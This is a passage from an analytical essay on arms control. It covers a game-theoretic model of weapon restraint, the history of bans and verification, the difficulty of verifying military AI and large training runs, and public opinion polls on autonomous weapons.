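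The game also assumes that each state immediately sees what the other has done. If a state could hide its weapons for several rounds, it would collect V several times before the other state began to punish it.

The result can also depend on whether "arming" means building a weapon or using it. A nuclear arsenal may deter attack, which gives it a high V, but in a nuclear war H would be enormous. This fits the record, since the nuclear powers have kept their weapons but none has used one in war since 1945. Watts similarly argues that states may refuse to ban a weapon outright and still accept limits on its use.

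### Fear of retaliation

Fear of retaliation can lead armies to give up a weapon in wartime, and Scharre and Lamberth consider it the main reason for restraint. Their survey includes a German bayonet of the First World War with a serrated back for sawing wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. No treaty required the withdrawal, and the British and French did not need a similar bayonet of their own to make this one dangerous for German soldiers to carry.

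Restraint based on fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate. Trabucco notes in her Hoover Institution essay that many colonial powers argued that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars among European nations. A European army could have fired the same bullets back, but most of the people these powers fought in their colonies could not. In the game, H for the colonial power would be close to zero, which puts the threshold close to 1. Restraint would then have to come from conscience or from the opinion of other countries.

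The threat of retaliation should also deter a government less if it expects to fall soon, because it has little to lose from what happens later. The threat can help sustain an agreement, but it can also destroy one. If one side wrongly believes that the other has cheated and responds in kind, the other side sees a real violation. Scharre and Lamberth therefore favour simple rules such as "no gas", since ambiguous rules can lead step by step to widespread use.

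### Why powerful states may want a ban

Powerful states have often tried to ban new weapons because they expected them to be effective, although Royse's rule suggests that nobody will restrict a highly effective weapon. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy gives an early example in his introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*. The American inventor Robert Fulton built a submarine in Napoleon's France, then signed a contract with William Pitt's British government in 1804. In October 1805 he blew up the ship *Dorothea* in front of Pitt and other officials. Six days later, Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and the British soon lost interest in Fulton. Earl St Vincent had called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". By the 1920s, after German submarines had nearly ended Britain's command of the seas, Britain wanted to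 outlaw submarines.

Weaker states may oppose such bans for the same kind of reason. In 1856, the Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France called the practice barbarous. The United States had a small navy and counted on privateers to strengthen it, so it refused to sign unless all private property at sea became immune from capture. Royse points out that Britain took a very similar position in 1874. Britain had no conscript army, and it refused to continue work on rules for irregular troops because it thought some of the rules would favour the continental powers that had one.

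A government can also change sides when its interests change. Britain refused to ratify the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, but supported renewing the ban in 1907, when it worried that aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy.

Watts finds that few, if any, attempts by leading powers to ban disruptive weapons have succeeded. He interprets the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which never worked, as an attempt to preserve the dominance of mounted nobles. The two-state game suggests why such bans fail. It assumes that both states lose H when both arm, but if everyone had submarines, Britain would lose its command of the sea, while a country with few battleships might be better off than before. If so, H would be negative for that country, and Britain could not deter it by threatening to build submarines too.

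This also explains an apparent disagreement in the table of criteria. Scharre and Lamberth count a weapon's threat to the existing order as a reason to want a restriction, while Watts counts it as a sign that the restriction will fail. States that benefit from the existing order want the restriction, but they need the agreement of states that don't benefit from it.

A leading power has a better chance of getting its rivals to accept limits on a weapon if they also gain something. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The two largest navies kept their lead, but all three countries avoided an expensive race. The United States had proposed a different exchange in 1856, offering to give up privateering in return for the safety of its merchant ships.

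### How many states must agree

Restraint becomes harder as more states are able to build the weapon. If each capable state has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, and each decides independently, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent with two states, 60 per cent with ten and 21 per cent with thirty. These figures are also illustrative, and real governments watch each other instead of deciding independently. That can make restraint even harder, because one state's violation gives the others a reason to break the agreement too.

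Punishment is also harder to target in a large group. If one of two rivals cheats, the other can arm in response, but in a group of thirty, a state that arms in response to one cheater also threatens the twenty-eight that kept the agreement.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the Cold War made arms control easier in one respect, despite the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries held most of the world's military power, so an agreement between them covered most of it. Some technologies, such as long-range ballistic missiles and weapons in space, have also been hard enough to acquire that only a few states could use them. Weapons that many countries can obtain require agreement among more countries.

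Governments that lack a weapon can still help get it banned. Crootof describes a possible snowball effect in which each government that publicly backs a ban makes others more willing to join. A rule that few states accept at first may even develop into customary international law, which binds states that never signed a treaty. But the support of these governments cannot replace that of the few states that have the weapon.

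### Whether military value is a fixed quantity

One objection to treating V as a fact that governments discover about a weapon is that military value is a judgement, shaped by norms and institutions. Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell's finding that armed forces readily accept weapons that resemble familiar ones, as the missile resembles the catapult shot, and tend to suppress those with no familiar predecessor. Early reactions to the submarine followed this pattern. An army that dislikes a weapon is unlikely to train with it or work out good tactics for it, so the weapon may perform badly for reasons that have little to do with its design.

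A ban can have the same effect. Crootof notes that many observers credit the Mine Ban Treaty with increasing the stigma attached to anti-personnel mines. She also finds that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without relying on the treaty that forbids them. Once a weapon is stigmatized, ambitious officers have less reason to build a career on it, and a defence ministry has less reason to pay for it. Someone who later compares weapons might then conclude that states banned certain weapons because they were useless, even though the bans themselves made some of them useless. If this happens often, some of the evidence for Royse's rule reflects the effects of bans rather than the reasons for them.

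Defenders of the rule can accept much of this. V in the game was always a government's estimate, so the condition for restraint stays the same wherever the estimate comes from. They can also argue that norms have most influence on weapons whose value is small or uncertain, and that it is hard to deny the value of a weapon that has clearly succeeded in battle. Crootof observes that states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons and far less willing after the invention of the aeroplane. Aeroplanes were better for bombing, and states used them for it despite their existing disapproval. Decades of campaigning have likewise failed to persuade nuclear-armed states that their arsenals are worthless.

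Uncertainty about a weapon can also make governments less willing to restrict it. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, cites doubt about how effective autonomous weapons will be as a major reason to expect states to resist a treaty specifically on them. A government may not want to give up a weapon before it knows what the weapon can do.

The reply is more convincing for aircraft and nuclear weapons than for gas. If Crootof is right that gas was useful, the ban shows that norms and fear of retaliation can together outweigh military value. But if Watts is right that gas never offered much, it was easy to ban. Judgements of its usefulness made since the ban cannot settle who is right, because the ban may have influenced them. A better test would compare what officers wrote about gas and other weapons before anyone proposed to ban them.

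## Why checking compliance decides many cases

In the two-state game, each state saw at once whether the other had armed. Real governments can often hide a weapons programme for years, and the longer they can hide it, the more they gain by cheating. Suppose a cheater can keep its weapon secret for k rounds. It gains V in each of those rounds, and after its rival finds out and arms too, it loses H in every later one. Cheating is then worth

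V(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) − H(δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + …) = [V(1 − δᵏ) − Hδᵏ]/(1 − δ)

A state has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, so the condition for restraint becomes

δᵏ ≥ V/(V + H)

When k = 1, this is the original condition. Because δ is below 1, δᵏ shrinks with each extra round of secrecy. The table uses δ = 0.9 and H = 8, which are again illustrative.

| Gain from cheating (V) | V/(V + H) | Longest secrecy at which cheating still doesn't pay |
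|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 15 rounds |
| 8 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 30 | 0.79 | 2 rounds |

If each round lasts a year, a rival has 15 years to discover cheating on a weapon of little value, but only two years for a very valuable one.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they don't always catch it. If inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheater in each round, a state has no reason to cheat as long as V is no larger than pδH/(1 − δ). With the same δ and H, p must be at least 11 per cent to deter cheating when V = 8, and at least 42 per cent when V = 30.

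But discovering cheating is of little use if nobody acts on it, so k measures the time until the rival responds. According to NIPP (2026), an American security think tank sceptical of arms control, the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a government needs two rounds to respond after discovering cheating, its inspectors must find the cheating within four rounds when V = 8, and no inspector could find it fast enough when V = 30.

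### Why states refuse inspectors

States could address secrecy by letting each other inspect, and both would save the cost of an arms race, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise may also see how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The first state can pay a cost c in each round for a chance λ of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. S is what the two sides save between them by having a deal, and G is what the first state gains from the weapon compared with being caught without it. A deal can deter cheating if

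δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

The left side is the largest reward that the monitoring state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. With the illustrative values δ = 0.9, S = 20, G = 100 and c = 1, the monitoring state must detect at least 38 per cent of failed attempts if λ is 0.1, and at least 93 per cent if λ is 0.2. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

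Sometimes spies and satellites can provide that level of detection without the other state's help. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement monitored this way a closed deal. In an open deal, the first state raises τ by admitting inspectors or handing over information. But the more it reveals, the more its rival could gain by attacking it or arming against it. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

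The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow inspections thorough enough that any cheating would certainly be detected.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The United States wanted Iraq to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons permanently. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and proved it and if the United States had lifted its sanctions and not invaded.

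American intelligence could not provide the proof. Iraq had concealed how far its nuclear programme had advanced before the Gulf War. Afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological one, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute. It still had the experts it needed to restart them. When American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes were continuing, they relied almost entirely on presumption.

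Inspectors with access to every site could have settled the question. But the United States was also trying to get Saddam overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

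Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be obstructing out of fear for the regime's safety. Many people have since explained the obstruction as a bluff to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the bluff and a lot against it.

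They also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is harder to accept. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to remove him. But the case is good evidence that a state without forbidden weapons can have a strong reason to turn inspectors away.

### Battleships and missiles

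The trade-off also helps to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

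In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then decided that it could not accept its own proposal because the inspections would have given the Soviet Union access to American secrets about stealth technology and radar. Negotiators narrowed the inspections before the two countries signed the treaty in 1987. American officials proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

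These cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but not how often it does, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to cover different periods and types of weapon rather than at random. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also demand inspections that it knows the other side will refuse. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) therefore asks why adversaries negotiate at all, and then how they could enforce an agreement.

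### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related idea on all 24 weapon technologies they could identify. They rated each one on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be higher when the technology is cheap.

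When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more information to detect cheating. Inspectors who come to look at one thing will learn about many others if integration is high. Some technologies changed over time, so Vaynman and Volpe had 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970. Best prospects for a deal (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections (16 cases) |
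| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Deals that need intrusive inspections (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970. A "dead zone" with almost no deals (5 cases) |

Nuclear technology is the most encouraging example of controlling a dual-use technology. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. States could tolerate them because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little else about a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military danger.

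Over time, it became harder to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies could tell what Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on such a ban failed.

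The two studies differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American analysts had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not tell the space programme from the missile force because both used the same boosters and facilities. The two became easier to tell apart when the Soviet Union later put its missiles in hardened silos and built larger rockets for space. Better satellites and this clearer distinction probably both helped.

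The evidence for the dead zone is thin, since it comes from only five cases. One of them, biotechnology, did lead to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe still count the case as support because the treaty had major verification problems. That is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, since both a missing treaty and a badly verified one would confirm it.

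### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The differences between military and civilian systems are likely to be hidden in the code, and AI is spreading through both armed forces and the economy. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

This is a forecast rather than one of their findings, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. They left out those that merely improve other weapons. The forecast also treats AI as a single technology, although the difficulty of checking compliance depends on what a rule covers. The forecast seems right for autonomy in weapons, because the same navigation software could steer a delivery drone or an armed one. A large data centre is easy to see, but an observer can't tell whether it is training a model for hospitals or for an air force.

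A rule that limited the amount of computing, whatever its purpose, would avoid the need to tell military uses from civilian ones, but it would also restrict civilian work. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that this would have been very costly if those vehicles were valuable to the economy.

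### Software inside a weapon

Lena Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution contrasts chemical stockpiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed, with algorithms, which "leave few physical traces". Scharre and Lamberth add that a missile with advanced software may look exactly like one without it. Even if a government let inspectors read the code, it could install different software after they left, much faster than it could build new missiles. If it can switch the software back before every visit, k has no upper limit, and fear of discovery can't deter cheating however small V is.

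Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways to make compliance easier to check. Governments could monitor software continuously or build the limits into hardware, but both need better technology. They could instead restrict features that outsiders can see. For example, a state worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could seek a ban on all small armed drones, including those that people steer. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. But armies would then also lose weapons that nobody objects to.

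Another option is to regulate behaviour, such as how close an autonomous warship may come to other ships. Vaynman and Volpe also favour this for technologies in the dead zone, although they concede that a rival would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

There is no accepted method yet for checking the software itself. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use radiation detectors to distinguish one type of missile from another by its neutrons, and experts on both sides could agree on what the readings meant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that research on how neural networks work internally cannot yet provide such evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable approaches for some AI agreements, but says that detailed rules on mobile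 AI devices such as weapons would likely face "severe political challenges".

### Checking large training runs

Large-scale computing is a more promising target because it needs chips, electricity and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to check activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a country declares follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no secret data centres.

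The working paper proposes six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three need little new technology. How well they work depends on people, as it did in Iraq, where a defector revealed the regime's secrets. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But those inspections would face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off,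 since a data centre may hold military secrets and valuable commercial models.

Researchers have begun to test some of the technical methods. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work an auditor could rule out by monitoring the power use of NVIDIA A100 chips while the owner tried to deceive the auditor. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so they set no useful limit. One deceptive schedule hid at least 41 per cent. When the auditor could rerun the declared work and the owner faced the tightest restrictions, the upper limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9 per cent.

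Even an imperfect check could slow a cheater down. Suppose a forbidden training run would take three months using a whole data centre, and the owner could spread it over a longer period without losing efficiency. The run would take about seven months with 41 per cent of the capacity, and more than four years with 5.9 per cent. Spies and whistleblowers would have far longer to discover it.

Other work is at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from a newer chip, the H200, in which the tester hid training inside work declared as serving a finished model. Testing a chip on an instrumented bench is much easier than testing a data centre whose owner may tamper with the sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all data entering or leaving a group of chips,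 but the design is only schematic so far. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), security features built into chips could not yet verify work spread across several chips, whereas the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

Even if all of this worked, it would not cover a small model running on a drone. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to reduce the danger. For example, an inspector might confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of computing without learning whether it could help someone build a weapon.

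### Agreements that lasted without inspectors

Several agreements have lasted without formal inspections. Scharre and Lamberth's examples include the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and the CCW. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies, including machine guns and laser weapons, that states agreed to limit without any cooperative monitoring. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states need some way to observe whether others are complying, but that this does not have to be an inspection.

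Some weapons were easy to see, so the Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification and SALT I left each side to check with its own satellites. Other weapons are easy to hide in peacetime but obvious once used. Soldiers under a gas attack know about it immediately and their army can reply in kind, so k is close to 1. Still other weapons offered so little advantage that slow detection did no harm. This is probably true of permanently blinding lasers, since armies kept their dazzlers.

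Autonomous weapons mostly lack these features. Survivors of a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person approved it, and the government that launched it can say that someone did. If autonomy proves as useful as many armed forces expect, V will also be high.

AI in nuclear command is even harder to observe, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could check compliance with any limit on it. Governments might still keep a promise to leave people in charge of nuclear launches if each feared that its own software could start a war by mistake. Each would then have little to gain by breaking the promise, even in secret.

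## What the public thinks of AI weapons

A government may keep a promise even when inspectors cannot check it, because breaking it would be unpopular. Whether public opinion could restrain military AI in this way depends on what people object to and how easily they change their minds.

Opponents of autonomous weapons also have a legal reason to study public opinion. The Martens Clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause means, but Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that campaigners cite opinion polls as a reason to prohibit the weapons.

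### The campaign's polls

The polling company Ipsos ran three similar international surveys on autonomous weapons between 2017 and 2021, the last two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In January 2017, 56 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, 24 per cent did not, and 19 per cent were unsure. In December 2018, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed their use and 22 per cent supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). The third survey, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, had nearly the same result. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 61 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in support and 17 per cent had no opinion.

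Opinion differed widely between countries. In 2018, opposition was highest in Turkey (78 per cent), South Korea and Hungary (both 74 per cent), while support was highest in India (50 per cent) and Israel (41 per cent). India was also the only country in the third survey where supporters outnumbered opponents, as The Defense Post reported in *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*. Having hostile neighbours does not seem to explain the support in India and Israel, because South Korea has them too and its people were among the most opposed.

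Some of these differences may come from the samples. Human Rights Watch (2021), which co-founded the campaign, says the samples represented the general population in 18 of the 28 countries. In the other 10, online surveys can easily miss people who are poor or live outside cities.

Opposing a weapon is also different from wanting a treaty against it, and in a 2019 poll for the campaign, YouGov asked about a treaty directly. Almost three in four respondents across ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a ban, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Only 13 per cent were against, and 14 per cent didn't know or preferred not to answer, as Swissinfo reported in *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots*. Support reached 81 per cent in Ireland and 80 per cent in the Netherlands. The governments of the leading military powers could have learned little from those two countries,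 but the poll does show that a ban was popular where people would have had little to give up.

Amnesty International reports that in 2018, 66 per cent of opponents worried that the weapons would "cross a moral line". In the third Ipsos survey, about 53 per cent of opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. If two-thirds of the 61 per cent who were opposed in 2018 had a moral objection, they made up about 40 per cent of all respondents. The rest either had no objection or had one that better technology or clearer rules might remove.

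### Which military uses people accept

The campaign's polls asked about one kind of weapon, while *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) from late January to early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

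The table shows average ratings for four of these uses in four of the countries. Below the ratings are average agreement with a moral principle, also on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of people who gave no rating for the fully autonomous system.

| | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
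| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| An AI-controlled defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 |
| No rating for the autonomous defence system | 23% | 25% | 33% | 25% |

The autonomous system had the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. AI targeting support was considerably more acceptable. A campaign that relied on public unease would therefore find more of it about autonomous weapons than about targeting software like Lavender.

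People in all four countries strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, but gave middling ratings to a machine that does so. Some may have assumed that an officer would switch the system on and remain responsible for it. Others may have cared less about the principle once they pictured a defensive system and an enemy. Agreement with the principle is therefore a poor predictor of support for a ban that covers defensive systems. This gap between principle and ratings also helps explain why the ratings look milder than the results of the Ipsos polls, which asked about autonomous weapons in general.

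Jungherr and colleagues then used regression to estimate how strongly each attitude was associated with support for military AI when the other attitudes were held constant. Belief in AI's benefits for society had the strongest association. People who rated those benefits one point higher were on average 0.45 points more supportive of military AI. For hawkishness, or willingness to see military force as necessary, the difference was 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together, but was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so two people from the same country often disagreed far more than the average German and the average American.

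In Slovic's surveys, people who dreaded a hazard wanted stricter regulation, but in this survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their own country needs it before an enemy uses it. Or people may rate AI as both risky and useful because they think it is important. It is also possible that some respondents chose high numbers whatever the question, which would make perceived risks, perceived benefits and support rise together. Because the survey took place at one time, it cannot distinguish these explanations.

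### Polls on AI companies and the military

Two American polls in early 2026 asked about limits on advanced AI models. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll from 25 February in which 53 per cent said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for autonomous weapons, and 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access. Support for the companies' right to set limits depended heavily on the wording. When the question mentioned only that the government might want to use the technology differently, 73 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans supported that right. When it spelled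 out the trade-off with national security, support fell to 58 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, commissioned a poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Seventy-three per cent wanted a person to approve the use of lethal force before an AI-powered system could kill a target, while 12 per cent did not and 15 per cent were unsure. The poll also asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow such uses:

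- 41 per cent wanted it to negotiate limits or safeguards
- 16 per cent wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the United States
- 12 per cent wanted it to require the company to allow those uses
- 31 per cent were unsure

Few people wanted to force Anthropic to cooperate, which is only weak evidence that the public supports arms control. A company's refusal doesn't bind the government, which can buy a model from another company or build its own. People could also support Anthropic because they dislike government coercion of business, without having any view about weapons.

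### What a foreign threat changes

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48 per cent of Americans opposed their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent were in favour (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed the weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent opposed. The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) is a little misleading, since the question was about other countries in general.

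The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found the same tendency in a survey experiment almost ten years earlier. Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when told that this would protect American troops. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defended this work against the political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found about 55 per cent of Americans opposed to such weapons. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that his scenarios were favourable to the weapons.

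A government that wants AI weapons will tell people that they save soldiers' lives, but campaigners will describe a drone that mistakes a group of farmers for fighters. Horowitz's experiment showed how opinion might move if people heard mainly from the government. A survey question that gives no context doesn't settle what the public would think either, because people rarely judge a weapon without someone trying to persuade them.

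None of this means that people who fear a rival stop wanting a ban. In the two-state game, a state that prefers mutual restraint still does better to arm if its rival has already armed. A citizen can reason in the same way. The polls that seem to contradict each other asked about different situations:

| What the question supposes | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other countries | Americans, 2025 | 39% for developing the weapons, 48% against |
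| Other countries develop them first | Americans, 2025 | 53% for developing the weapons, 32% against |
| Governments negotiate a ban | Ten European countries, 2019 | Almost 75% for a ban, 13% against |

The table doesn't prove that the same people hold both views, because the Europeans might have answered Gallup's questions differently from the Americans. It is better to ask the same people about both the weapons and an agreement to limit them, as *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) did with 2,500 Americans. Respondents supported lethal autonomous weapons more when they were told that rivals or allies were already developing them. But this information did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI in war.

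The best available evidence suggests that a foreign threat makes people want the weapon, while their support for shared limits stays about the same. Warnings about a rival's programme are therefore likely to increase support for a government's own programme, but not for a treaty. However, the evidence comes from one country, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect on support for cooperation.

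DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that concern for security can override opposition to these weapons. But news that allies were building them also raised support, even though an ally's weapons are not a threat. Some respondents may have decided that the weapons must be useful or acceptable if friendly countries were building them. If so, one democracy's early decision to deploy autonomous weapons could make them more acceptable in others, even if no rival is building them.

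The nine-country survey provides only modest evidence that fear of a particular enemy drives opinion. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the association was small. In Italy, support was only about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale among people who did not trust Russia at all than among those who trusted it completely. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to see less need for it.

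### Accuracy, responsibility and dignity

If autonomous weapons improve, people who object to them because the weapons make mistakes may change their minds, but people who think a machine should never decide to kill would have no new reason to. Rosendorf and colleagues tested how much these objections matter in an experiment with 999 Americans.

Respondents read about a counterinsurgency operation with a UN mandate and said whether they would prefer the commander to send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, which varied the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and whether the text explicitly said military leaders were responsible for civilian deaths. Ordinary polls can confuse dislike of autonomy with dislike of war, but both options here involved killing the insurgents, so the choice separated the two.

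Most people preferred a remote-controlled drone to an autonomous one at first. But when the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target, support shifted to it quickly and substantially. Telling people that commanders would take responsibility had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with the same respondents, the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

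This suggests that present opposition may not last. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than people at identifying targets, the public could start to demand them to protect civilians. But the experiment gave respondents an error rate and asked them to believe it. In a real war, governments would claim that their weapons were accurate, journalists would find cases where they were not, and most people would have no way to check the error rate.

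The result about responsibility is also less decisive than it seems. A survey's statement that a commander is accountable may not convince people who doubt that armies punish their own officers, and a credible court might have more effect.

Until recently, most of these experiments used American respondents, and many described the enemy as terrorists, which could have inflated support. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*. According to a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China.

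Research on nuclear weapons has found a similar pattern. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist target. People were more willing to choose the nuclear strike when its advantage in effectiveness was larger. Opposition to autonomous weapons is unlikely to be any firmer, because they lack the decades of stigma attached to nuclear weapons.

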